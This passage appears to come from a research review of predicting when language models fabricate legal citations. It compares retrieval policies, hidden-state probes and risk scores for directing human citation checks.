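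| Policy | Natural Questions: correct | TriviaQA: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 63.6% |
| Always search | 49.6% | 61.0% |
| Decide from graph links | 49.0% | 63.6% |
| Decide from page views | 49.8% | 63.2% |
| Perfect choice | 60.8% | 73.6% |

These results are little evidence that the outside features identified the questions the model would get wrong. On each question set, deciding from graph links or page views was about as accurate as the better of the two fixed policies, and far less accurate than a perfect choice. Each set had only 500 questions, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Marina and colleagues also found that graph links, page views and text frequency were highly correlated, so adding more measures of popularity may not help much.

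### Reading the model's internal state

Naboulsi used a different kind of evidence, the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A simple classifier, called a probe, learned from these numbers to distinguish invented citations from real ones. It was trained on 2,294 citations written by an 8-billion-parameter model and achieved an AUROC of 0.886 on 2,293 others from different questions.

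Naboulsi tested whether the probe was merely detecting hard questions. The proxy for difficulty was how readily the base model produced any citation in response to the same question. A second probe, trained to predict this proxy from the hidden states, separated invented citations from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.522. On obscure and unanswerable questions alone, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.895 and the second probe 0.530.

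The proxy contains no information about citation counts, courts or dates, so the gap does not show that structural predictors fail. The proxy came from four responses per question and could take only five values. Base models also cite so rarely that the proxy may measure their willingness to cite more than the difficulty of the question.

The study's legal fabrication rates for finished models barely differ between well-known and obscure cases but are much higher when no correct citation exists. These rates roughly imply that a predictor based only on whether a case is well known or obscure would have an AUROC of about 0.52, rising to about 0.70 if it could also identify the unanswerable questions. This result favours including A in a question-level model, although a continuous citation count might predict fabrication better than a split into two groups.

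The probe is applied to each citation after the model has written it, whereas a question-level predictor has to work before the model answers. A fair comparison would have to remove this advantage. Users of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can't run the probe, because it needs access to the model's internal numbers, but they can use citation records, which work with any model.

The 0.886 also comes from only one small, compressed model and pools law, science and medicine. A probe that Naboulsi trained on general true and false statements scored 0.947 on similar statements but 0.434 on citations, no better than chance. A legal study could include the probe's score and the structural variables in one regression and test whether together they predict better than the probe alone.

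### Using a risk score to direct checking

Software can quickly check whether every cited case exists, whatever its risk score. The score is more useful for deciding which opinions a person should read, since reading them takes time.

A score trained to predict fabrication would be dangerous for choosing which citations to check, because it can miss misstatements of real cases. Suppose a set of documents contains 80 citations to famous cases and 20 to obscure ones. The model invented 2% of the famous citations and 30% of the obscure ones, and another 10% of each group misstate a real case. A lawyer who checks only the 20 obscure citations will find 79% of the fabrications but only 20% of the misstatements.

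Such errors occur even with Supreme Court cases. In the audit by Dahl and colleagues, GPT-4 gave contradictory summaries of the cases' holdings. Models may learn names better than details from repetition. For the most prominent entities in Li's test, models answered 73% of questions about names correctly but only 47% of questions about founding years. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

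Separate scores for fabrication, misquotation and misstated holdings would reduce this danger. A checker could then multiply the probability of each error by the harm it would do. A 5% chance of misstating the precedent an appeal depends on may deserve attention before a 30% chance of a wrong page number in a background citation.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the citations with low risk scores. If they check only the high-risk ones, they will miss the errors in the rest, and a predictor retrained on their records will rate famous cases as safe only because nobody checked them.
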